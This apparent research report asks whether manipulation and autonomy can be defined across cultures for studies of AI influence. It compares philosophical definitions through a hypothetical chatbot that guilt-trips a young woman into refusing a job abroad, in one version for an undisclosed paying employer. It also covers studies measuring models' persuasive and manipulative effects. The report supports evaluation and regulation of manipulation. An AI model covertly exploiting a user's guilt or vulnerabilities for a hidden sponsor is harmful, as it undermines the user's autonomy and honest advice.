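# Can Manipulation and Autonomy Be Defined Across Cultures for Research on AI Influence?

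## What a definition that holds across cultures would have to do

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works without force or threats and by some means other than giving good reasons. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which influences of this kind count as manipulation, and most of their proposals rely on the idea of autonomy, a person's governing of his or her own choices and life. Both ideas took their present shape mainly in English-speaking and European philosophy. AI systems that give advice, sell things and keep people company now have users almost everywhere, so researchers who want to know whether such a system manipulates people have to decide whether one definition will work for all users.

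### Why the research needs a definition

Researchers don't need a concept of manipulation to measure how far people change their minds after talking to a chatbot. They can ask how strongly people agree with a statement before and after the conversation, and subtract. But the difference doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, lists a number of such experiments in a table of models' manipulation capabilities. In one, 2,190 people talked with a model about a conspiracy theory, and their belief in it fell by 16.5 percentage points, an effect that persisted two months later. In another, political propaganda written by a model moved its readers by 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. The model's effects in the two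 experiments are similar in size, though the table notes that reducing belief in the conspiracy theory was arguably a good thing.

Counting a model's manipulative moves, comparing one model with another, or banning a practice first requires a definition of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls its measure of belief change "persuasive efficacy" instead of "manipulative efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones.

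Research teams define manipulation differently. For Akbulut and colleagues, it is influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the critical feature is a goal that the system pursues covertly and that the user has not agreed to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements. A companion app might openly tell a lonely user that its goal is to get her to renew her subscription, and then play on her fear of being alone. The app exploits a vulnerability but hides no goal, so two competent teams using different definitions could study the same transcript and report opposite results.

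Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares conceptions of manipulation to searchlights, since each illuminates some phenomena and leaves others dark. He adds that the choice of conception also affects what engineers build. A disclaimer may prevent manipulation if the term covers only hidden influence, but it does not help someone under open pressure, which a broader definition would include.

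In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise a chapter by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who suggests asking what worries people when they call an influence manipulative, and then whether that feature is a problem, rather than starting with a definition. This is sensible advice for judging a single case. It helps less with ten thousand transcripts in several languages, because the people labelling them need a shared instruction, and that instruction amounts to a definition.

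### Five kinds of influence

Suppose a doctor wants a reluctant patient to take a drug. If she explains the evidence, including the side effects, and answers his questions, she uses rational persuasion, which is influence through openly offered reasons and evidence that the person can weigh and reject. If she threatens to stop all his treatment unless he takes the drug, she coerces him, because she removes options he would otherwise have had. If she says the drug has no side effects when she knows it has several, she deceives him by deliberately causing a false belief. If her clinic renews the prescription automatically unless he objects, it nudges him, which means it arranges the choice to favour one option while leaving the others open.

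A medical example of manipulation comes from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses. A doctor lets her patient see that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He is not convinced that he needs it, but he takes it because he is a little intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her.

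The boundaries between these kinds are less clear than the examples suggest. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, whereas Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, treats it as separate but related, like coercion and rational persuasion. Nudges are even harder to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", though the two figures are equivalent, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this manipulates anyone. Manipulation also can't be defined as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion, because that would include dressing well for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulative.

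Bengio and colleagues draw the usual distinction between manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. They add that in practice "this distinction is contentious", since researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and tell it apart from legitimate influence. The disagreement they describe is not specifically about culture. It is among specialists, many of whom share a language and training, so a cross-cultural definition has to start from a boundary that experts have not settled. This also affects developers, who must define manipulative output before they can monitor a model for it. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will also curtail some useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

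### A job abroad

A 24-year-old woman has a job offer in another country and asks a chatbot whether to take it. The chatbot advises her to turn it down. It describes how hurt her parents would be if she left and reminds her of what she owes them for raising her. She turns down the job.

It is quite possible that the same woman would get different advice from a language model depending on whether she mentioned where she lived. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited three models, comparing their answers to prompts in English and in other languages, with and without a statement of the user's country. When the prompt named a country, all three models' answers moved towards collectivist values, which put the group and its obligations before the individual, by roughly 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. The baseline came from American prompts alone, so part of that gap may reflect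 the choice of countries rather than the effect of naming one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists inducing guilt among ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, but adds that making someone feel guilty about what she plans to do is perhaps not manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. Whether the chatbot manipulated her therefore seems to depend on whether leaving one's parents is wrong, and people disagree about that. The wording doesn't settle the question either. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. At least four facts outside the chatbot's words could change the answer.

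- Whether the claim is true. Her parents might be heartbroken, in which case the chatbot has told her something relevant. If they have been urging her to go, it has told her a falsehood.
- Who set the chatbot's goal. She may have asked it to help her think through her family's feelings. But a local employer that wants to keep its young staff may have paid for the advice, or the model may have learned from user feedback that family guilt gets results, without anyone intending it.
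- Whether she knows of that goal. Advice from a service that her parents openly pay for is different from the same advice when she believes that the service is neutral.
- Whether she accepts the duty. If she already believes that children owe their parents this much, the chatbot has reminded her of one of her own reasons. If she doesn't, it has used a lever that happens to work on her.

An investigator could in principle check the first three in much the same way anywhere. Culture matters most plainly for the last, which is easy to get wrong because she may have rejected the duty years ago even if nearly everyone around her believes in it.

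### Four tests

A definition would have to do four things to hold across cultures. This list of four is new to this report and is not established in the literature.

1. People from different cultures can understand the definition, in their own languages, and apply it to a case.
2. They sort the same cases in the same way.
3. They give the result similar moral weight, so that "manipulative" is about as serious a charge in one place as in another.
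4. Measurements built on the definition are comparable, so that the same score means the same thing in different groups.

A definition can pass one and fail the next. Take the proposal that to manipulate is to make someone feel or believe something that does not fit the situation, which is roughly the view of one family of philosophers. One reader comes from a town where most people expect grown children to stay near their ageing parents, and he thinks that guilt fits a daughter who plans to emigrate. Another grew up in a family that regarded leaving home as the whole point of growing up, and he thinks that the guilt is absurd. Both have understood the definition perfectly well. Yet one calls the chatbot's advice honest counsel and the other calls it a guilt trip. The definition passes on understanding and fails on sorting. (The two readers might also live on the same street.)

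Readers would sort messages more consistently under a cruder rule, such as one that counts a message as manipulative whenever it argues for a choice by mentioning someone else's hurt feelings. Readers almost anywhere could flag the same lines, and their tallies might well be comparable between languages. But the first reader would see nothing wrong with most of what he had flagged, so the rule lacks moral weight. Readers would also agree easily only because the rule ignores all four of the facts that bear on the woman's case.

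Sorting and moral weight correspond to two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates: how to identify manipulation, and when and why it is wrong. Jongepier and Klenk complain that writers on online manipulation often move from "manipulative" to "immoral" without an argument, although some manipulation may be harmless or even desirable. A moralised definition, which makes wrongness part of what the word means, connects the two by stipulation, so any disagreement about right and wrong becomes a disagreement about which cases count. A researcher who only wants to know how often a model uses a certain tactic can perhaps do without agreement on moral weight, but a regulator who wants to ban the tactic in several countries probably needs it.

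A definition can fail the test of measurement even when people agree about everything else. Suppose two groups think the chatbot's advice is equally manipulative, but the first tends to avoid the ends of a seven-point scale and answers 4, while the second answers 6. The researcher would report a two-point gap that reflects only how the groups use the scale. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points to evidence that people who endorse individualism are less likely to choose the midpoint of a scale, even on questions unrelated to culture.

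Evidence from related concepts is mixed. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, participants were given examples of abstract values produced by people in another country, and could reliably match most of them to the values they stood for. This is an encouraging sign that people from different cultures could understand the same definition. But *Culture is Everywhere* cites disagreement even between related cultures about what counts as hate speech, so people might still classify cases differently. Manipulation looks more like hate speech in this respect, because people who use the word are usually accusing someone.

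### Culture is not nationality

In 1952 the anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Clyde Kluckhohn counted 164 definitions of culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, find a common core in most of them: values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artefacts that are relatively stable and that a population shares. Culture has that meaning here, and the population can be a nation, a religious community, a profession or a generation of migrants' children. For the woman with the job offer, the relevant part is what the people she lives among believe about parents, duty and leaving, and which ways of raising the subject they consider fair.

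Most comparative research uses countries as its units, largely for convenience. Survey data are easy to average by nation, as *Cultures and Persons* observes of the classic studies. Using countries may also make sense because schools, laws and (until recently) media have mostly stopped at borders, so values might cluster within them.

According to Taras and colleagues, country is a good stand-in for culture only if people within a country differ little in their values and people in different countries differ a lot. They tested this with 558 studies that used the framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, the standard questionnaire approach to cultural values since 1980. About 80% of the variation lay within countries. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites even higher estimates, with variability within countries 9 to 15 times as large as variability between them, for both personality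 traits and values.

If country accounts for 20% of the variation in people's values, leaving 80% unexplained, a guess about someone's values based on her country's average will typically be off by only about 11% less than a guess that ignores her country (the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89).

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, in *On “Nationology”*, defend the nation as a unit of analysis. They argue that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging over many people removes random noise and reveals a country's central tendency. They are right that noise in individual answers makes the share of variation within countries look larger than it is. But even a real central tendency describes only the average. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so the spread within a country matters more than the mean when the question is whether that person accepts the duty.

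Language is not a much better substitute for culture than country is. In an example from *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca and a patient in Buenos Aires may all speak Spanish, but they differ considerably in their beliefs about health and the norms they work under. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. Few studies of AI influence have samples that would allow comparisons by profession or class. Akbulut and colleagues recruited their 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, which they call "locales". The word is well chosen, because a difference between three groups of online workers may come from culture, but may equally come from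 income, education or who signs up for such work.

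## Philosophical definitions of manipulation and where culture enters them

Most definitions of manipulation include a term that has to be interpreted before the definition can be applied to a case, such as a "fitting" emotion, a "good" reason or a "hidden" tactic. Such a term is a local parameter if people interpret it using local norms. The standard may come from the influencer's own view of what is fitting, the target's view, or the view of the target's community. Some philosophers instead use a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Two readers can therefore accept the same definition but disagree about whether a case is manipulation, because they take the standard from different sources.

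The case of the woman whom a chatbot talked out of taking a job abroad is a useful test if some of the facts stay fixed. Suppose that in both of the following versions, her parents really would be hurt if she left. In the "open service" version, she asks a service with no stake in her decision to help her think about her family. In the "secret employer" version, a local employer pays for the advice to keep its young staff, and she doesn't know it. Whether she owes it to her parents to stay remains an open question.

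### Influence that bypasses or damages reason

Philosophers often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this means the influence produces her choice without any input from her deliberation, which is how people imagine subliminal advertising works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hardly anything meets that condition. Nagging and guilt trips don't, and neither does the chatbot, since the woman thinks over what it tells her. A looser reading covers every non-rational influence, but then graphic smoking warnings that contain no new information count as manipulative, and so do many appeals to the Golden Rule. The obvious fix is to accept some emotional appeals as rational, but that requires a way to decide which ones, which the definition was supposed to provide.

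A more promising approach treats manipulation as damage to someone's reasoning. On Massimo Renzo's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Culture enters this definition through the word "reasons". If a duty to her parents is among the woman's reasons, the chatbot helped her respond to it. If it isn't, the chatbot led her astray, and it manipulated her if someone intended that. The encyclopedia notes that accounts of this type have to specify which reasons count, since reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential. Until they do, each reader will probably apply a different standard.

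In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition doesn't rely on a list of reasons. A person can deliberate well and still reach a conclusion that outsiders think mistaken, so researchers can apply the definition without deciding whether a claimed duty is real, though they must still decide what respect involves. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein gives the test case of a father who wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. The father mentions that he raised the child for years, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. Some readers will think he is listing facts that a grown child ought to weigh, while others will think he is cutting the child's deliberation short.

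People can disagree about respect even within a family. Sunstein's mother told his father, who had a brain tumour and about a year to live, that the doctors had found nothing serious. Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong to lie. This uncertainty may not matter much for legal purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein thinks that a right against manipulation needs only an approximate definition, one that picks out what governments should regulate. That is plausible for a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 and adds $90 in fees, but an approximate definition helps much less with appeals to family duty.

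### Faulty beliefs and misplaced guilt

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something barely relevant to the choice. Moving someone's feelings is therefore not manipulative in itself. If you describe starving children to me so vividly that I feel as sad as you think I should, Noggle calls that non-rational counselling.

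Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* tests this account on two stories about Janice and her father. In one, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father wants her to save her money, and he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her company. Her father spends a weekend telling her that this was wrong, and she feels guilty and gives the money back. Although he uses much the same method both times, Barnhill calls only the Brazil story manipulation, because Janice's guilt is excessive there but appropriate after the theft.

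The contrast is persuasive because nearly everyone thinks embezzlers should feel guilty. People agree less about whether daughters who emigrate should. The woman's guilt is fitting if grown children have a duty to stay near their parents; otherwise it is as misplaced as Janice's guilt about Brazil. To apply the definition to her, we must first decide whether that duty exists, which a theory of manipulation can't settle.

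The definition therefore depends on whose standard applies. Noggle originally chose the influencer's, and Barnhill follows him in the draft. On this view, a devout uncle who urges the woman to stay and sincerely believes in the duty doesn't manipulate her, but an employer who uses the same words while privately thinking the duty is old-fashioned nonsense does. This has some appeal for cross-cultural research, since an investigator needs to know only what the influencer believes. But it implies that a fanatic with sincere but absurd standards could never manipulate anyone into guilt. A chatbot may also have no view about which guilt is fitting, and its designers may never have thought about it.

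Other philosophers, among them Jason Hanna, require that the mental state actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks, so the fanatic can count as manipulative even if he is sincere. But nobody can look up whether grown children must live near their parents, so people who label transcripts are likely to rely on their own upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related complaint by Sarah Skwire about a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call various marketing practices manipulative. She accuses them of "contempt" for the decisions of people poorer than themselves, because they infer manipulation from choices that they consider irrational. A researcher from a family in which everyone leaves home could likewise wrongly infer that a woman who stays near her parents has been manipulated.

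One could also ask the woman whether she accepts the duty. This accounts for disagreement within a society, which a community standard would ignore. Her own standard is also imperfect, because she may accept the duty as a result of a childhood full of guilt trips.

Noggle revised his theory in 2025, partly because nagging and peer pressure don't seem to involve any faulty belief or emotion. He now holds that the mistake manipulation induces can also be an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. Akrasia is judged by the target's own standard. If the woman had concluded that she should go, and gave in because she couldn't bear the guilt, she made a mistake whatever anyone else thinks daughters should do. That part of the theory should therefore apply across cultures. It is less certain that pressure generally works through akrasia, since someone who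 gives in to nagging may sensibly judge that an hour's peace is worth giving in for.

### The target's interests

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's 1996 account but thinks it covers too much. In one of her invented cases, a political adviser tells President George W. Bush that making decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves policies for that reason. The adviser encourages self-interest that even he considers excessive, yet he seems only to be giving advice. Barnhill therefore adds that the target must fall short in a way that is typically not in the target's self-interest, or is unlikely to be in their interest in the present context.

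The condition includes the word "typically" because manipulation sometimes benefits people. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine does him good, but Barnhill still thinks the nurse manipulates him. The word also makes the condition harder to apply across cultures, because it's unclear whose lives determine what is typical. Undue guilt that keeps the woman with the job offer at home works against her interests if she thinks of her life as her own project. If she counts her parents' happiness as part of her own good, the same guilt may serve her interests, and the condition may not be met even though the chatbot's words are the same. Researchers could use her own values to determine her interests, but people misjudge their interests, sometimes because someone has manipulated them.

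Barnhill also restates her definition in everyday terms, as making someone succumb to a weakness. She means traits that we consider weaknesses before we theorise about them, and she includes "just tender-heartedness" among the traits that guilt trips target. Many people would call tender-heartedness towards one's parents a virtue.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. This definition doesn't refer to duties or fitting emotions. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. The vulnerability may be a bias that most people share or something personal, such as a teenager's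 insecurity or a borrower's desperation.

The open service hides nothing from the woman, so it doesn't manipulate her. In the case of the secret employer, she knows that guilt is moving her but doesn't know that the guilt is part of a plan to keep her in the country. Susser and colleagues count a strategy as hidden if the target isn't conscious of it at the time, so the employer manipulates her.

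Culture enters because the same behaviour can be open to one person and hidden from another, depending on what they already know. Suppose sellers in a market open at three times the price they expect to get. Local buyers know this and haggle. A tourist takes the opening price for an honest estimate, pays two-thirds of it, and thinks she got a good deal. Or suppose that in some town, praising a visitor's scarf is a polite way of asking for it. A neighbour would understand the request and could decline with a set phrase, but a foreigner hands over the scarf and thinks the idea was hers.

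Under this definition, the seller may not be manipulating the tourist, for either of two reasons. She could perhaps have learned the routine by asking at her hotel, in which case the influence wasn't fully covert. Or the seller may assume that she knows the routine, in which case he doesn't intend to hide anything. Neither reason applies to a seller who seeks out tourists because they don't know the routine, but he probably is manipulating them. The definition can handle such cases if the investigator knows both the local routine and how much of it the buyer knew.

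Barnhill also objects that a person may be "lucidly aware" that her father is trying to make her feel guilty, and how, and still give in. Susser and colleagues treat the attempt at concealment as central, since someone who knows about an influence can take it into account. They suspect that influencers like the father have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That is hard to believe of a teenager who nags for a new phone, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

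A compromise is to treat covertness as a sign of manipulation but leave it out of the definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) roughly does this, calling covertness a good proxy on average but warning that relying on it sometimes backfires. Research on AI still often uses hidden influence as a working definition of manipulation. For example, the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* requires that the system's objective be hidden from the user.

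### Indifference to reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain the influencer's choice of method. In an example he borrows from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters rational arguments, but only because she has worked out that arguments will win this election, and she would have used anything else that worked better. Klenk thinks she manipulates her voters even though her arguments may be good.

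The goal needn't be one that anyone intended. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking customers in, and Klenk thinks this function is enough, even if no designer meant to trap anyone. The definition therefore applies fairly easily to software.

On Klenk's definition, the woman's case depends on why the chatbot mentioned her parents. If the secret employer's system chose family guilt because guilt keeps people at home, it manipulated her, even if her parents' pain is real and she does owe it to them to stay. The open service may have manipulated her too. If its developers trained it to win users' approval, its advice may have taken this form because users like such advice. An investigator can examine why a system gave its advice without deciding whether her guilt is fitting. Of the philosophical definitions considered here, Klenk's probably depends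 least on local norms.

The phrase "revealing reasons" still leaves some dependence on culture. Klenk suggests comparing the influencer's method with the one that someone who wanted to reveal reasons would have chosen. To do this, a researcher has to know how to show a reason to that particular person. A proverb or a story about a grandmother may reveal a reason to one listener and seem like padding to another. Klenk concedes that he still has to specify the ideal, and that the definition may cover too many AI systems. The second worry seems serious, since a system designed only for engagement counts as indifferent to reasons even when it tells its users something true and helpful.

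### Pressure short of coercion

Another group of philosophers treats manipulation as pressure. The influencer makes refusing less attractive, as the doctor does when she lets her patient see that a refusal will upset her, but the pressure isn't strong enough to be coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver place the threshold for coercion at incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most of these writers claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so tricks that exert no pressure are not counterexamples to their view.

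How hard it is to refuse varies with culture. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who devised the doctor example, say that the physician's role and authority exert heavy control over the patient, who would find refusing awkward and difficult. A patient who routinely argues with doctors would feel little of this difficulty, while one whose parents taught him never to contradict a doctor might find refusal almost unthinkable. If manipulation depends on how hard the target finds it to refuse, the doctor manipulates the deferential patient and hardly affects the argumentative one. If it depends on what a rational person would resist, we need to know how much deference is rational, and people will answer partly from local custom.

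The chatbot describes a bad consequence that leaving would already have, and it adds none of its own, such as sulking if she goes. On the pressure account, then, the chatbot is probably not manipulating her in either version of the case. The same reasoning wouldn't cover her parents if they had said the same things themselves, or a companion app that claimed to be heartbroken. Repeating a true description often enough may also count as pressure, but then so would a doctor's repeated warnings to a patient about an untreated illness.

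### Definitions written for AI systems

Several of these definitions require intention, and it is unclear whether language models have intentions. Philosophers dispute the requirement even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to inattentive relatives. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan manipulates them without consciously intending to.

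Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that notions of manipulation vary along four axes: incentives, intent, harm and covertness. By their definition, a system manipulates people if it behaves *as if* it had an incentive to change them and were acting on it deliberately and covertly. A system has such an incentive if influencing people would serve its objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which applies similar ideas to European law, gives the example of recommender systems that may gain from making users more predictable. It also quotes a proposal that a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which distinguishes systematic behaviour from accidents.

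An investigator can look for "as if" intent from outside. For example, she could invent a hundred users who have the same job offer but different weak points, such as family duty, loneliness or worry about money. If the chatbot finds each user's weak point and always advises the user to stay at home, it behaves as if it had a plan. The investigator can run this test without an opinion about what daughters owe their parents. Carroll and colleagues also leave harm out of their final definition, so nobody has to decide whether staying at home is bad for the woman. But they keep covertness, so the difficulty about locals and tourists still applies.

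Marcello Ienca, in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023), sets four requirements for manipulation, which are intentionality, non-transparency, an asymmetry of outcome and a violation of autonomy. The secret employer meets the first two. The third is less clear. The employer keeps a worker while the woman loses a career abroad, but she may think ten more years near her parents are worth more than the career. The fourth depends on what autonomy is, which philosophers also dispute.

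Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, drops intent altogether. Data providers, developers and operators all shape a model, so it may affect users in ways that no single person intended. Cheong defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness, and lists six elements:

- the user's beliefs, ideas, behaviour or decisions change;
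- the change comes mainly from interacting with an AI system;
- the user lacks full awareness of the influence, or hasn't given informed consent to it;
- the mechanism is subtle, such as exploiting a bias or personalising content;
- the influence may build up over repeated conversations;
- the system can influence large numbers of people at once.

This covers a great deal, since hardly anyone is fully aware of what has shaped their opinions. Cheong cites research in which an Anthropic model preferred a good democracy to a strong economy 99% of the time, while 56% of Americans chose democracy and 83% of Russians chose the economy. If a Russian user drifts towards the model's view without noticing, the model may well have manipulated him by Cheong's definition. But a model that always preferred the economy could do the same to an American, and one that split its answers evenly might pull both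 users towards the middle. We need a baseline to say which answers leave people's views undistorted, and people in different places would choose different baselines.

Cheong might accept a definition this broad, having argued that eliminating AI manipulation entirely is unrealistic and that continuing human oversight is a better goal. An overseer can work with a broad definition more easily than a researcher who has to count cases.

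If a definition of manipulation doesn't require intent, nobody has to prove what a company or a model had in mind, which would be difficult in any culture. But the definition then needs another condition to separate manipulation from all the ordinary influence that people fail to notice, including that of parents and newspapers. The obvious candidate is harm. To apply it, we have to decide whether a young woman who stays near her parents has lost anything, which is again a cultural question. "As if" intent looks like the better option, because it removes most of the difficulty of proving intent without needing a harm condition.

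### The verdicts compared

The table applies each definition to the open service and the secret employer. Several verdicts are conditional because the definitions behind them leave a standard unspecified.

| Definition | Who or what sets the standard | Does the open service manipulate her? | Does the secret employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read literally | No one in particular | No | No |
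| Interfering with her response to reasons (Renzo) | No one in particular | Only if she has no duty to stay and someone meant to mislead her | Probably, if she has no duty to stay |
| Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | No one in particular | No, if the advice leaves her room to weigh it | Probably, because the employer conceals its purpose |
| Faulty mental states (Noggle, 1996) | The influencer | Only if its designers think her guilt unwarranted | Yes, if it wants her to believe the advice is neutral or thinks her guilt unwarranted |
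| Faulty states that work against self-interest (Barnhill) | The influencer, for what is faulty; unsettled, for her interests | Only if its designers think her guilt unwarranted and such guilt works against her interests | Yes, if it thinks her guilt unwarranted and such guilt works against her interests |
| Covert exploitation of vulnerabilities (Susser and colleagues) | What the target knows or could easily find out | No | Yes |
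| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | What explains the choice of method | Depends on why it mentioned her parents | Yes |
| Pressure short of coercion | The target, or a rational person in her place | Probably not | Probably not |
| "As if" intent and covertness (Carroll and colleagues) | The system's behaviour and what the target knows | No | Yes, if its advice systematically serves the employer |
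| Four requirements (Ienca) | Unsettled, for outcome and autonomy | No | Yes, if she loses by staying and it violates her autonomy |
| Influence without full awareness (Cheong) | What the target knows | Possibly | Yes |

Secrecy about the employer changes more of these verdicts than anything else, and an investigator can check for it in any culture. Disagreement about family duty matters most when nobody has concealed anything. The definitions in a study restricted to hidden sponsors would therefore work fairly well across cultures, but the study would miss a chatbot's open attempts to guilt-trip people, which are where people from different backgrounds are most likely to disagree.

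### Does calling something manipulative mean that it is wrong?

A "yes" in the table doesn't mean that anyone did wrong, because the definition isn't moralised. The simplest moralised definition, "wrongful influence other than coercion", makes wrongness part of the meaning of manipulation, just as defining murder as wrongful homicide makes it part of the meaning of murder. Most philosophers avoid such definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Allen Wood argues that words like "manipulation" should pick out objective facts about a situation, which can then give us reasons to condemn it. With a moralised definition, we would have to judge the influence wrong before we could call it manipulation.

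Some people regard "manipulative" as a thick concept, a word like "cruel" or "generous" that both describes and evaluates. Sunstein replies that a manipulative act may be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On a moralised definition, someone who thinks the interrogator did nothing wrong would have to say that he didn't manipulate the terrorist at all, which seems strange. One can avoid this without making wrongness part of the definition, by holding that manipulation always counts against an act but that other considerations may outweigh it.

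The choice affects whether people can classify cases the same way. Under a moralised definition, two people who agree on every fact about the chatbot will still label it differently if they disagree about whether its owner acted permissibly. A non-moralised definition prevents that, but it may still require another kind of moral judgement. Noggle's 1996 definition allows that manipulating someone can be right, but applying it to the woman requires knowing what guilt is fitting, which depends on what she owes her parents. That is a moral question about her conduct rather than the chatbot owner's. Definitions based on covertness or indifference come closer to avoiding moral judgements.

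People may also find little to object to in a neutral definition. Shlomo Cohen counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes well, and he thinks manipulation isn't typically bad. People from two societies could agree that all of Cohen's cases are manipulation without learning which ones to condemn. They might also have good reasons to judge the same case differently. Patricia Greenspan observes that people have often recommended manipulation to women who can't pursue their ends openly. A wife's manipulation may deserve more sympathy where she has no legal say over the family's money than where she has an equal say. Regulators who adopt a neutral definition still have to decide which manipulation to forbid, and those in different countries could decide differently while all applying the definition correctly.

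## Philosophical accounts of autonomy in several traditions

Marcello Ienca's definition of manipulation requires a violation of autonomy, so researchers can't apply it without defining autonomy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), the philosopher John Christman divides self-rule into a capacity to rule oneself and the independence of one's deliberation from manipulation by others. Together, the two definitions risk being circular. If manipulation is influence that violates autonomy, and autonomy is partly freedom from manipulation, neither definition helps a researcher recognise manipulation or autonomy. Christman treats the capacity to rule oneself as the core of autonomy, and an account of autonomy is useful for defining manipulation only if it can describe that capacity without referring to manipulation.

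People from different traditions may disagree about what autonomy is, how much it matters compared with family or harmony, or whether it belongs to individuals or families. Two researchers who disagree only about how much autonomy matters can count the same violations, even if they disagree about how serious those violations are. If they disagree about who has autonomy, one may record a violation where the other sees a family making its own decision.

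### Endorsing one's own desires

Procedural accounts hold that a desire is a person's own because of how she relates to it or how she came to have it, whatever the desire is for. Harry Frankfurt's version relies on desires about desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette may also want the craving not to move him to smoke. If he smokes anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse, so he isn't governing himself. The woman whom a chatbot talked out of a job abroad may want her guilt to guide her, because she thinks a decent daughter would let it, or she may hate being so easy to move. Frankfurt's account implies a violation of her autonomy only in the second case, whatever her neighbours think of daughters who emigrate.

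But an influence could shape what a person endorses. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman who has grown up believing that women ought to be subordinate to men, and who on reflection approves of her own submissiveness. She passes Frankfurt's test. We could ask whether she endorses that approval, but her upbringing could have shaped that answer too, and there is no obvious place to stop asking.

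Gerald Dworkin started from a similar view but later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, autonomy in his revised account involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with them. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* adds that he required some ability to change one's preferences and to act on them. An influence would violate autonomy in this sense by damaging those abilities. A companion app that gives a user reasons to stay every evening might do that, though a single piece of advice seldom does.

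On Christman's account, a desire isn't autonomous if the person would feel alienated from it after thinking about how she acquired it, provided that nothing distorts her thinking. Researchers could apply this test almost anywhere by telling the woman that an employer paid for the chatbot's advice and asking whether she still stands by her decision. If she does, the decision was probably autonomous in Christman's sense, however badly the employer behaved. If she feels that the wish to stay was never really hers, the decision wasn't autonomous. Researchers would need to interpret her answer carefully, because people defend decisions they can no longer undo, and anger at a deceiver may lead someone to disown a wish she had all along.

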